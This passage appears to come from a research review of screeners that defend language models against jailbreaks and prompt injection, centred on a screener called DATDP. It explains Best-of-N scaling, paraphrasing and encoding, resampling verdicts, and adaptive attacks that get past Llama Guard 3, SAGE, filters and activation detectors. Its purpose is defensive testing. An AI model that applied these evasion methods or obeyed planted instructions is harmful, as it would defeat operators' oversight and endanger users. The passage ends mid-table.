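Reading across accounts helped, but it caught fewer campaigns at the lower false positive rate used with more traffic. Even a 1.47% rate would produce about 400 false alarms among 27,200 harmless conversations. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so false alarms would outnumber real attacks by even more.

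Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They tested ten ways of screening, including a version of the grouping method. Each screener was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. One had exact information about which piece of code each request would supply, so misreading the messages can't explain its failure.

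The two results can both be right. The grouping monitor looks for traces that the pieces of an attack share, and most of its simulated background traffic was unrelated to hacking. In the harder test, honest users asked for the same pieces. Grouping should therefore work better when the pieces of a task are unusual than when many people need them.

Splitting a task doesn't always work, either. Sun and colleagues started with 491 candidate tasks, and the attacking model could split and reassemble only 262 of them into working programs.

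### Instructions in documents and tools

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending email or running code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. A screener that reads only the user's message is right to pass the request, since the user asked for nothing harmful. DATDP is this kind of screener, so it would not check the email that contains the attack.

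A developer could run DATDP on each email or web page too. DATDP looks for trickery, so it might catch the planted instruction, but an attacker could also aim the instruction at the evaluator, much like the messages that fooled the 2022 prototype.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on both split tasks and planted instructions, in about 6,200 simulated agent conversations. The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues released in 2025 along with monitors that read a conversation as it grows. The table gives AUCs for three monitors that all use Gemma 4 26B.

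| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks taken together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

Reading the whole conversation helped with split tasks, but the monitor that judged the tasks' overall purpose did little better than chance on planted instructions. The monitor that judged what the agent was doing did well on both. An evaluator that sees the whole conversation can therefore still fail if it is asked to judge the wrong thing.

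The score of 0.521 partly reflects how the test defines harm. The examples it labels harmless also contain planted instructions, but the agent refuses to follow them. The test therefore marks a monitor wrong for flagging the malicious email itself, although many developers would want to know about it.

Raising the alarm at the right time was harder. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. With at most 10% false positives, the monitor that judged actions caught 94% of the split tasks, but its first alarm came in that period for only 43%. Most of the other alarms came too early, often while the agent was still doing innocent preparation. A single model wrote all the conversations, so real ones may be harder to judge.

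Some guard models can't make use of the extra material. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of agents at work, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harm or raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3 and Qwen3Guard-4B scored 8.3, while the general model GPT-5.2 scored 66.5. Training a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on conversations and agent records raised its score from 9.8 to 66.4. LLM evaluators like DATDP's may need less retraining than guard models to read such records, but even GPT-5.2 was far from reliable.

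### Delay and privacy

A screener that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads the equivalent of 210 messages over a conversation of 20 equally long ones, and DATDP would repeat each reading for every vote. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that avoids this by condensing each turn into a compact numerical summary and comparing the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, the classifier had half the false positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7 and a higher F1, at 93.9. The researchers work for the security company Zscaler, and these are the company's own results.

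Reading conversations across accounts needn't slow most users down. The grouping monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic because it rarely ran the language model that reads related conversations. Screening the target's answers is more noticeable to users, because the service must either hold back the text until the check finishes or show words it can't take back.

The more messages a screener reads, the more it intrudes on users' privacy. A conversation-level screener needs only the current chat, while an account-level one has to keep older messages that the user may have assumed were no longer in use. A screener that reads across accounts compares one customer's messages with those of strangers, and a false alarm may lead to a person reading them.

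Some services are designed so that the operator can't read users' conversations, even suspicious ones. *HE-Guardrail* concerns homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on encrypted text without decrypting it. Any screening of the conversation history on such a service would also have to work on encrypted text.

Linking accounts also reduces honest users' privacy. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, which would make it harder for attackers to keep opening new accounts. But honest users would have to identify themselves too, including those with good reasons to ask a medical or legal question anonymously.

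## What happens when the attacker can try many times?

An attacker whose prompt is blocked can usually send another. If a screener passes 0.3% of an attacker's prompts, and each prompt's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 prompts gets through is 26% (1 − 0.997^100). With 1,000 prompts, the chance is 95%. The target model may still refuse the prompts that get through, but the attacker needs only one harmful answer.

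Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses on the small model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. With SAGE, in which the target model judges each message before answering it, 99.8% of tries produced nothing harmful. With Llama Guard 3 as a separate screener, the figure was 95.6%. A single try was therefore about twenty times as likely to produce something harmful with Llama Guard 3 as with SAGE. But over all 100 tries, the attacker succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3.

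### The scaling law

If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *N* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Because *p* varies widely between requests, easy ones succeed within a few tries and hard ones may take thousands. The attack success rate for a set of requests therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula describes this curve well for Best-of-N:

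−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* reflects how well the model resists at the start, and *b* how quickly that resistance weakens with extra tries. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, −log(ASR) falls along a straight line. The slope *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied a lot.

The formula also predicted later results fairly well. When it was fitted to the first 1,000 tries with text prompts, its average error in predicting the success rate at 10,000 tries was 4.4 percentage points. Its predictions tended to be too low for the models that BoN eventually broke most often. Hughes and colleagues suggest that BoN may eventually jailbreak any request, but say this needs to be tested with many more tries.

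We can fit the formula to Claude 3.5 Sonnet using two of the published results, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) is 0.892 at the first point and 0.248 at the second. Multiplying the number of tries by 100 therefore divides −log(ASR) by 3.59, which gives *b* = log(3.59)/log(100) ≈ 0.277 and *a* ≈ 3.20. The fitted curve predicts 75% at 6,000 tries, and Hughes and colleagues report 74%.

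### Is it really a power law?

Biroli argued in September 2026 that the effect of more tries doesn't follow a power law. A power law has a fixed exponent, but in his experiments the exponent kept growing, from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. He explains this with a model in which each request has its own barrier to a jailbreak. If the barrier heights follow a bell curve, the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries and never reaches a fixed value.

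Biroli measured 1 − ASR, the share of requests not yet jailbroken, whereas Hughes and colleagues used −log(ASR). The two measures are close when most requests have been jailbroken (0.22 and 0.25 at a success rate of 78%) but far apart at lower success rates. Some of the drift in the exponent comes from this choice, since the original formula also implies that the exponent for 1 − ASR rises at first. But under that formula the exponent should then level off at *b*, and Biroli saw no sign of that.

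His model also made better forecasts. He fitted it to 100 garbled versions of each request on two small Qwen models, then predicted the share of requests that would still have failed to jailbreak the model after 10,000 versions. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the rival formula of Feng and colleagues. A plain power law was even less accurate under some graders.

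Biroli also disputes a report by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan that the curve eventually switches to exponential growth. In any finite set of requests, one is the hardest, and once the others have been jailbroken, the curve depends only on the odds of jailbreaking that one. He found that the switch came later when he used more requests, which suggests that the limited size of the test set causes it.

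This is good evidence that the exponent isn't constant in small open models. It is weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Biroli didn't test. Most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of garbling letters, and his main grader was unreliable. When people checked a sample of the answers it had flagged on one Qwen model, they judged only 14% harmful. The pattern still held with stricter graders.

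The difference matters to a defender mainly at very large numbers of tries. If Biroli is right, attackers break through the last resistant requests sooner than the power law predicts, so extrapolating from a short test would underestimate the risk. A screener may also change how the attack success rate grows with the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues adapted Feng and colleagues' formula to an attack on SAGE, and it predicted a success rate of 55% at 100 tries, where they had measured 67%. Its prediction for 1,000 tries was 64.5%, still below the rate they had measured at 100, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of tries.

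### The 500-fold estimate

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that DATDP makes BoN "500 times or so harder". They assume the screener blocks roughly 99.7% of garbled prompts in any dataset, and they expect it not to change the scaling law's exponent.

The arithmetic is slightly off. Blocking 99.7% lets through 1 prompt in 333, and a factor of 500 would require blocking 99.8%. The data could support a higher figure, though. With Claude as the evaluator, about 1 in 660 garbled prompts got through. Of the 2,045 that had already jailbroken a model, which matter most to an attacker, only one got through.

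If every try has the same 1 in 500 chance of passing the screener, an attacker who makes *N* tries gets about *N*/500 of them to the target. Putting *N*/500 into the scaling law multiplies *a* by 500^*b*, which is about 5.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and leaves *b* unchanged, as Armstrong and colleagues expected. At 10,000 tries, only 20 prompts per request reach the target, and the success rate falls from 78% to about 25%.

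| Tries per request | No screener | 333-fold cut | 500-fold cut | 2,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78% | 29% | 25% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 52% | 48% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 71% | 68% | 57% |

Only the 78% was measured. The rest of the table comes from the fitted curve, and the figures for a million tries are extrapolated well beyond the data. The 13% is also doubtful because it depends on just five prompts reaching the target, and Hughes and colleagues ignored the first five points when they fitted their curves.

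The 25% figure doesn't depend heavily on who is right about the power law. A hundred tries are five batches of 20, so on average they can break at most five times as many requests as 20 tries. Since 100 tries broke 41% of the requests, 20 tries must break between 8% and 41%, and any scaling law that fits the data will give a figure in that range.

So a screener that blocks 99.8% of prompts might still let an attacker get harmful answers to a quarter of the requests, down from 78%. It also makes the attack more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter attackers. On GPT-4o, BoN cost about $9 for 100 tries at each of 159 requests, or roughly 6 cents a request, and got harmful answers to half of them. If blocked prompts cost as much as answered ones, needing 500 times as many tries would raise the price of the same result to about $28 a request. Limiting how many messages an account can send,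 or suspending accounts after repeated blocks, would probably deter more attackers than the price does.

### Do the leaks spread evenly?

The calculation assumes that a prompt's chance of passing the screener is unrelated to its chance of working on the target. If the conflicting-demands argument is right, prompts that pass the screener should work less often than those it blocks, and the true success rate would be below 25%.

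It also assumes that leaks are spread evenly across requests, but DATDP's were not. Claude's seven leaks came from four requests, with three from a single request for racist abuse. That request had perhaps 29 garbled versions in the data, so its leak rate may be around 10%, which would mean the attacker needs only about ten times as many attempts.

Clustering helps the defender on the other requests. In the extreme case, all the leaks would come from those four requests, and the attacker could never succeed on the remaining 155. That would limit the attacker to 2.5% of the set, even with the same average leak rate. But DATDP's results don't show how close it comes to this extreme. A request with no leaks in 29 versions could still have a leak rate of nearly 10%, and an attacker with 10,000 tries would find even a very rare leak.

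A developer should look at which requests get past the screener as well as how many. The same average rate could mean that a screener occasionally lets through an offensive article, or that it reliably lets through one dangerous request.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage, the share of requests that succeed at least once within a fixed number of tries, counts what this attacker cares about. Zhang and colleagues made *M* = 100 tries at each request and counted the number of successes, *k*. The chance that a random selection of *N* of those tries contains at least one success is

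1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*m*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *m*. Coverage is the average of this over all the requests.

If an attacker tries three requests 100 times each and they succeed 0, 2 and 50 times, 17% of tries succeed overall. With 10 tries per request, the chances of at least one success are 0%, 19% and 99.9%, so coverage, the average of these chances, is about 40%. With all 100 tries, coverage is 67%, because two of the three requests have succeeded at least once.

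The formula is meaningful only if the tries differ. In an early version of the experiment, one attack sent the same prompt every time to a target set to give its most likely answer, so a hundred tries were the same try repeated. Zhang and colleagues noticed this, turned the target's randomness back on and ran the experiment again. They recommend that testers count the distinct answers to each request, because the fault can't be seen in any single answer.

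### Paraphrases against Llama Guard 3

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to screen prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and tried 100 HarmBench requests in several forms. In one, they garbled the letters, as in Best-of-N. In another, a small language model reworded the request on every try while keeping its meaning. They also restated the request in a different format, either sending the same encoded prompt repeatedly or changing the wording each time before encoding it.

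| Form of the request | Tries passed by the screener | Requests with at least one pass | Requests jailbroken | Jailbroken with no screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, repeated | not reported | not reported | 5 | 52 |
| Garbled letters (BoN) | 2.6% | 53 | 16 | 89 |
| Paraphrased | 30.6% | 86 | 52 | 69 |
| Encoded, fixed wording | 13.2% | 14 | 13 | 95 |
| Encoded, varied wording | not reported | not reported | 57 | 99 |

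Without a screener, garbling succeeded on 89 requests and paraphrasing on 69. With Llama Guard 3 in place, garbling succeeded on 16 and paraphrasing on 52, more than three times as many. A developer who had tested the screener only against garbling (BoN) might have expected a similar drop for paraphrasing.

Varying the prompt helps the attacker because Llama Guard 3 nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. With the fixed encoding, it passed all 100 copies for 10 requests, none for 86 and some for 4, so repeating a blocked prompt almost never helped. When the wording varied, each try was another chance to get past the screener, and the number of jailbroken requests rose from 13 to 57.

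These counts also let us check the reasoning behind the 500-fold estimate, using a screener that lets more garbled prompts through than DATDP does. Llama Guard 3 passed 258 of the 10,000 garbled prompts, and about 23 of those (9%) drew harmful answers. With no screener, 11% of garbled prompts did. So for Llama Guard 3, whether a prompt passed the screen was nearly independent of whether it drew a harmful answer.

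The leaks did cluster on certain requests. If the 2.6% leak rate had been spread evenly, at least one prompt would have got through for about 93 requests, but this happened for only 53. An average of 2.6 prompts per request reached the target. Based on the results without a screener, we would expect that many to jailbreak between 18 and 29 requests, slightly more than the 16 measured. The simple calculation seems to be a reasonable guide here, if a little too favourable to the attacker.

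Garbled prompts can also be harder to screen than paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with WildGuard, first converting the text to lower case and removing unusual characters and spacing. WildGuard passed 44.7% of garbled prompts but only 10.6% of paraphrases, and the attacker succeeded on 78 requests by garbling and 26 by paraphrasing. They report that this contradicted their prediction that paraphrases would get past both screeners more often. WildGuard apparently screens reworded prompts better than misspelled ones, while the reverse is true of Llama Guard 3.

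The cleaning step didn't unscramble the letters, so all 100 garbled versions of each request stayed distinct and the attacker had just as many prompts to try. Used without WildGuard, cleaning raised the success rate of a single garbled try from 11.3% to 15.0%, presumably because the tidier text was easier for the target to process.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest having a model reword every prompt before the target receives it. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, a published defence that answers five rewordings of the prompt and takes a vote. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of a single encoded try from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 tries only fell from 95 to 93. This was despite an unrealistic advantage, since the voting step had access to the unencoded request.

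### Fixed and sampled verdicts

A self-check such as SAGE has a different weakness, which is that it samples a new verdict on every try, so an attacker can resend the same prompt until it passes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the encoded prompt got past SAGE on fewer than 5% of tries, but within 100 tries it had succeeded on 67 of the 100 requests. Repeating the plain request succeeded on only 7, so the attack needed both the encoding and the repetition.

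Of the designs tested, SelfDefend is the most similar to DATDP. It runs its separate checking model at temperature zero, a setting that removes almost all randomness from the output, so the same prompt gets essentially the same verdict every time. The attacker can still resample the target model's answer to any prompt that passes.

To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the encoded attack with the target's temperature at 1 (randomness on) and then at 0 (randomness off). They used a corrected version of the encoding in this later round, so SAGE's figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 59 here instead of 67. Each cell gives the number of requests jailbroken out of 100, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

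| Target | No defence | SAGE (target checks itself) | SelfDefend (separate checker) | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96, then 83 | 59, then 16 | 21, then 13 | 9, then 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97, then 74 | 12, then 0 | 21, then 17 | 10, then 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98, then 86 | 17, then 1 | 20, then 16 | 9, then 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95, then 81 | 25, then 14 | 18, then 15 | not tested |

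SAGE's losses fell steeply when the randomness was turned off, much more than the undefended model's did. On the three smaller models, most of the attacker's success against SAGE had come from redrawing the verdict. SelfDefend's losses changed much less, and on three of the four targets they fell by about the same proportion as with no defence. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could be due to chance.

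SAGE lost fewer requests than SelfDefend, the separate checker, on Gemma and Qwen, even with the randomness on. But SAGE's losses varied more across models, from 12 to 59 requests, compared with 18 to 21 for SelfDefend. SAGE depends on the target model refusing when its own analysis flags a prompt. Gemma and Qwen refused 97% of the encoded prompts outright, but Llama-3.1-8B refused only a third outright and often wrote out the safety analysis without reaching a refusal.

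Zhang and colleagues tried a seemingly obvious fix, requiring a clear verdict, in two versions of SAGE's instructions, and both lost more requests on all four targets.

Running the check as a second step isn't enough by itself either. LLM Self Defense has the target review its own answer in a separate run, yet attacks succeeded on 58 to 97 requests across the three smaller models. It screens answers instead of prompts, so the comparison with SelfDefend isn't direct, but the result suggests that the choice of checker matters as well as running the check separately.

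Zhang and colleagues recommend screening with a separate call that gives a fixed verdict. They didn't measure how much delay this would add, how much computing power it would use or how many messages it would wrongly block.

### How serious were the successes?

All of these counts come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly at the small end, and from a limit of 100 tries. A current flagship model might refuse many of the prompts that got past the screeners, but about the same number would still pass a prompt screener, because it classifies each prompt before the target model receives it. WildGuard let through at least one garbled prompt for each of the same 93 requests on all three targets that Zhang and colleagues tried.

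They also relied on a single grader, GPT-5-mini. It agreed only moderately with one author's labels on 100 answers from an earlier project, none of which came from a Best-of-N attack. WildGuard graded the same answers from the main experiment and agreed with GPT-5-mini 87.6% of the time, but it usually counted more successes. The comparisons between defences are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

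Many of the successes were also fairly harmless, and some answers only restated the task or gave an outline with no content. Zhang and colleagues regraded SAGE's failures, counting only answers with specific, usable details. This cut its first-round failures from 67 requests to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen and from 15 to 1 on Gemma. They didn't regrade the results for SelfDefend or Llama Guard 3, so we don't know how many of the 52 successful paraphrased requests produced anything useful to an attacker. The share of useful answers could be similar, or it could be higher, because paraphrases might draw fuller answers than an encoding that leads the model to fill in a template.

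### Where DATDP would probably fall

Zhang and colleagues didn't test DATDP, so its place among these designs can only be inferred. DATDP's evaluator runs separately from the target, as in SelfDefend. It takes several votes on each prompt and blocks the prompt if more than a third are yes. Each vote is sampled, but the total varies much less than a single vote.

How much DATDP's verdict on a repeated prompt varies depends on the number of votes. The table shows the chance that an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times gets it past DATDP at least once, assuming independent votes.

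| Chance of a yes on each vote | 5 votes (Claude version) | 25 votes (Llama version) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 70% | 96% | 1% |
| 80% | 49% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 4% | under 0.01% |

With 25 votes, resending a prompt will almost never change the verdict unless the evaluator is quite unsure about it. With 5 votes, even a prompt that Claude flags in 80% of votes would get through about once in 150 sends. Claude's votes seem to be more consistent than Llama's, so few prompts may split its votes this way. To stop attackers from getting a prompt through by resending it, a developer could store the first verdict and reuse it.

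DATDP should therefore resist simple repetition much better than SAGE does. It has no such protection against new wordings, because each paraphrase gets a fresh set of votes and has no stored verdict to reuse. DATDP leaked about 0.1% of garbled prompts with either evaluator, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 3. But we can't use that to predict its leak rate on paraphrases, because the relationship between the two rates differs between screeners. Llama Guard 3 leaked twelve times as many paraphrases as garbled prompts, while WildGuard leaked about a quarter as many paraphrases as garbled prompts.

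A direct test would take fairly little compute. DATDP's verdict doesn't depend on the target, so a tester could give it the same 100 paraphrases of each of 100 requests and count the requests for which at least one paraphrase passes. With Claude as the evaluator, that would take 50,000 short evaluations, and the tester would need to run a target only on the prompts that passed. A harder test would use an attacker who learns from each blocked prompt instead of rewording at random.

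## What happens when the attacker adapts to the screener?

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, notices which changes get a prompt further, and builds on them, while an attacker who rewords at random learns nothing from a blocked prompt. A static test uses a fixed set of old prompts, so it can't measure how well a screener withstands an adaptive attacker.

### What the attacker knows and sees

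To test a screener against an adaptive attacker, the tester has to decide how much the attacker knows about the screener, what each reply reveals, and how many tries and how much computing power the attacker has. Security researchers call these assumptions the threat model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access can inspect a model's internals and calculate how a change to the prompt would affect its output. An attacker with partial access sees the output and some scores, such as the model's confidence in each possible answer. The most restricted attacker sees only the final text or verdict.

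The developer controls part of this by choosing what a user sees after a block.

| What the user sees | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|
| A message saying that the screener blocked the prompt | The screener's verdict |
| The same refusal the target would give | Only that the prompt failed |
| A confidence score | Whether a change helped, even if the verdict stayed the same |

DATDP's error message reveals the verdict but not the vote count, which would be more useful to an attacker. If the yes votes fell from five out of five to three, the attacker would know the prompt was closer to passing, even though DATDP still blocked it. If DATDP returned an ordinary refusal instead of an error message, the response time might still reveal that the screener had stopped the prompt.

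An attacker could also test prompts on a private copy of DATDP, because Armstrong and colleagues published the instruction and the code, and anyone can download Llama-3-8B. Message limits and account suspensions wouldn't affect these tests, and the attacker could then send the real service only the prompts that got past the copy. A developer could use a different instruction or evaluator model, but this would help only if the changed screener blocked those prompts.

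Security researchers assume the attacker knows this much, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak through former employees, published papers and guesswork, and a developer may not find out. A stolen key is also much easier to replace than a whole design.

Nasr and colleagues also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They wouldn't consider a defence truly computationally secure if a GPU cluster could break it in a day. This is a strict standard, and a developer who mainly wants to make misuse slower and more expensive could reasonably accept less.

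### Earlier failures in image recognition

An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, including separate detectors for altered pictures. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker could fool the classifier and its detector at the same time.

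Attackers on image systems had to meet two demands at once, and they managed it. That is some evidence against the conflicting-demands argument, which is that a prompt will struggle to satisfy both the target and the evaluator. Text gives attackers less freedom, though, because a prompt still has to convey the request to the target, while a program can slightly alter thousands of pixels without visibly changing the picture.

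Automated attacks are also less effective against language models than against image defences, where programs that used little compute did far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing programs for attacking language models as slow, compute-intensive and routinely worse than expert humans. One well-known program makes about 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer therefore can't assume that running one standard program is a strong test.

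### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. The team argued that those tests were too easy because they used old prompts, or standard attack programs with little computing power, and did not adapt the attacks to the defence. For each defence, the team chose the methods they thought most likely to work and used feedback from the defended system to improve the attacks.

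| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions to the target | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Train the target further | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Put a separate filter in front | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% |
| Run a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80%, 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Data Sentinel is the attacker's accuracy at making the model do a different task, which was about as high as with no defence. The tests used different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Still, the original results were a poor guide to how well the defences would work against an adaptive attacker. MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported a 2% attack success rate on the benchmark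 where the adaptive attack reached 96%.

Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little, but most attacks still worked. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Against a version running on Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

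The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes earned a high score without achieving their goal. The team also warns that grader models can be fooled just like the defences. This is a particular concern in tests of LLM evaluators, since the grader and the evaluator do similar jobs and could make the same mistakes.

### The four filters

Of the twelve defences, the filters are the most similar to a prompt screener. The team tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as office messages and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

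| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the static attack, so a static test on this benchmark would have shown that they were weak. PIGuard's static result was much more misleading, because the filter stopped every static attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard was also the strongest of the four filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

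The filters did make the attacker work harder. The median number of queries rose from 13 to between 21 and 46, a factor of about 1.6 to 3.5. These medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate how hard it is to get past PIGuard. The increase is far smaller than the 500-fold estimate for DATDP, which assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt.

The results also depended on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter. PIGuard reduced this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, but PromptGuard made no difference.

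Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, which is another reason to be cautious about the combinations that Luo and Han recommended.

### What the human attackers achieved

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. They didn't know which model they were attacking, and nobody told them it might have a defence, so they could adapt only to its responses.

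At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares a group's combined results with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Some of the successes must have been very rare. In one challenge, the success rate against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0% with or without the Protect AI filter, so fewer than 1 in 2,000 submissions worked. Account limits might stop most attackers before they made that many submissions.

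The contest's success rates are a poor measure of the filters. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and only 9.3% without it, but the filter probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which could raise the success rate.

### Do these results apply to an LLM evaluator?

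DATDP differs from these filters in several ways that should help it. Three of the four filters are small classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and don't reason about a message before judging it. Google hasn't published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. The attacker could also see the filters' confidence scores, but DATDP doesn't reveal such scores.

Prompt injection is also harder than a jailbreak to recognise from the text alone. A planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as sending an email, which is harmful only because the user never asked for it. A jailbreak prompt seeking help with a weapon has to convey that harmful request somehow, which gives the evaluator more to detect.

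Adaptive attacks also defeated RPO and Circuit Breakers, the two defences in the study that were built mainly against jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on 96 to 100% of requests from HarmBench, which also supplied DATDP's requests. But both defences strengthen the target instead of screening prompts, so the results don't show whether the prompts that the target answered would also get past an evaluator.

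Data Sentinel is a closer match because it uses a language model to examine the input. It gives the model a trivial task involving a secret word and tells it to ignore the input. If the model fails the task, the input has probably hijacked it. An attacker therefore has to hijack the target model without hijacking the checking model, and DATDP relies on a similar conflict. The adaptive attack succeeded at this. But Data Sentinel doesn't check whether a request is dangerous, and the attacker was only trying to swap one harmless task for another, such as sorting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. Hiding a dangerous request from an evaluator that checks for danger should be harder.

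An LLM evaluator is vulnerable too, because it has to read text the attacker wrote, and that text can sway its verdict. Kang and colleagues' test of a GPT-4o-based evaluator suggests that using a capable model doesn't remove the problem. DATDP would probably still do better than PromptGuard against an adaptive attacker, but we can't infer from its BoN results how much better.

### Detectors that read the target's internals

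Some screeners monitor the target model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. JBShield, for example, checks for a signal of a harmful subject and a signal of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported that in some settings on Llama-3-8B, no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker had tried to weaken the harm signal.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger attack for the same model. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings and 53.4% in the attacker's best setting. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples didn't fix the problem. JBShield needs both signals to flag a prompt, so the attacker could evade it by suppressing only the harm signal.

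With DATDP, by contrast, either danger or trickery should be enough for a yes vote, so an attacker has to avoid both. This should make DATDP harder to evade, but it also gives the evaluator more ways to block a harmless prompt.

JBShield's developers had tested it against an attack adapted to the defence, but the attack was too weak. Adaptive testing is therefore good evidence for a defence only if the attack is strong. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that checks signals across several layers of the model. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That result is promising, but they were testing their own defence, and their attack may also have been too weak.

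Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, adapted attacks to four existing detectors, each set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One of them, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of the attacks. Without being flagged, 78% jailbroke Llama 2 and 90% jailbroke Vicuna. The paper's own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, still caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it.

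These attackers had full access to the target's internals, which outsiders don't have for a model like Claude. The paper's comparison of detectors also doesn't assess how well SelfDefend or Llama Guard withstand adaptive attacks, on the grounds that attacks on separate screening models aren't directly comparable. So the two papers add to the evidence that static results can mislead, but they don't show how often an adaptive attacker would get past a screener like DATDP.

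### What feedback adds

An adaptive attacker makes many tries, so some of its success could come from repetition alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. In the study, language models attacked one another in 21 scenarios, most of them involving planted instructions or protected information. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see the defending model's earlier responses, while the defending model began each round with no memory of the last.

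| Defending model | Attack succeeded in round 1 | Attack succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
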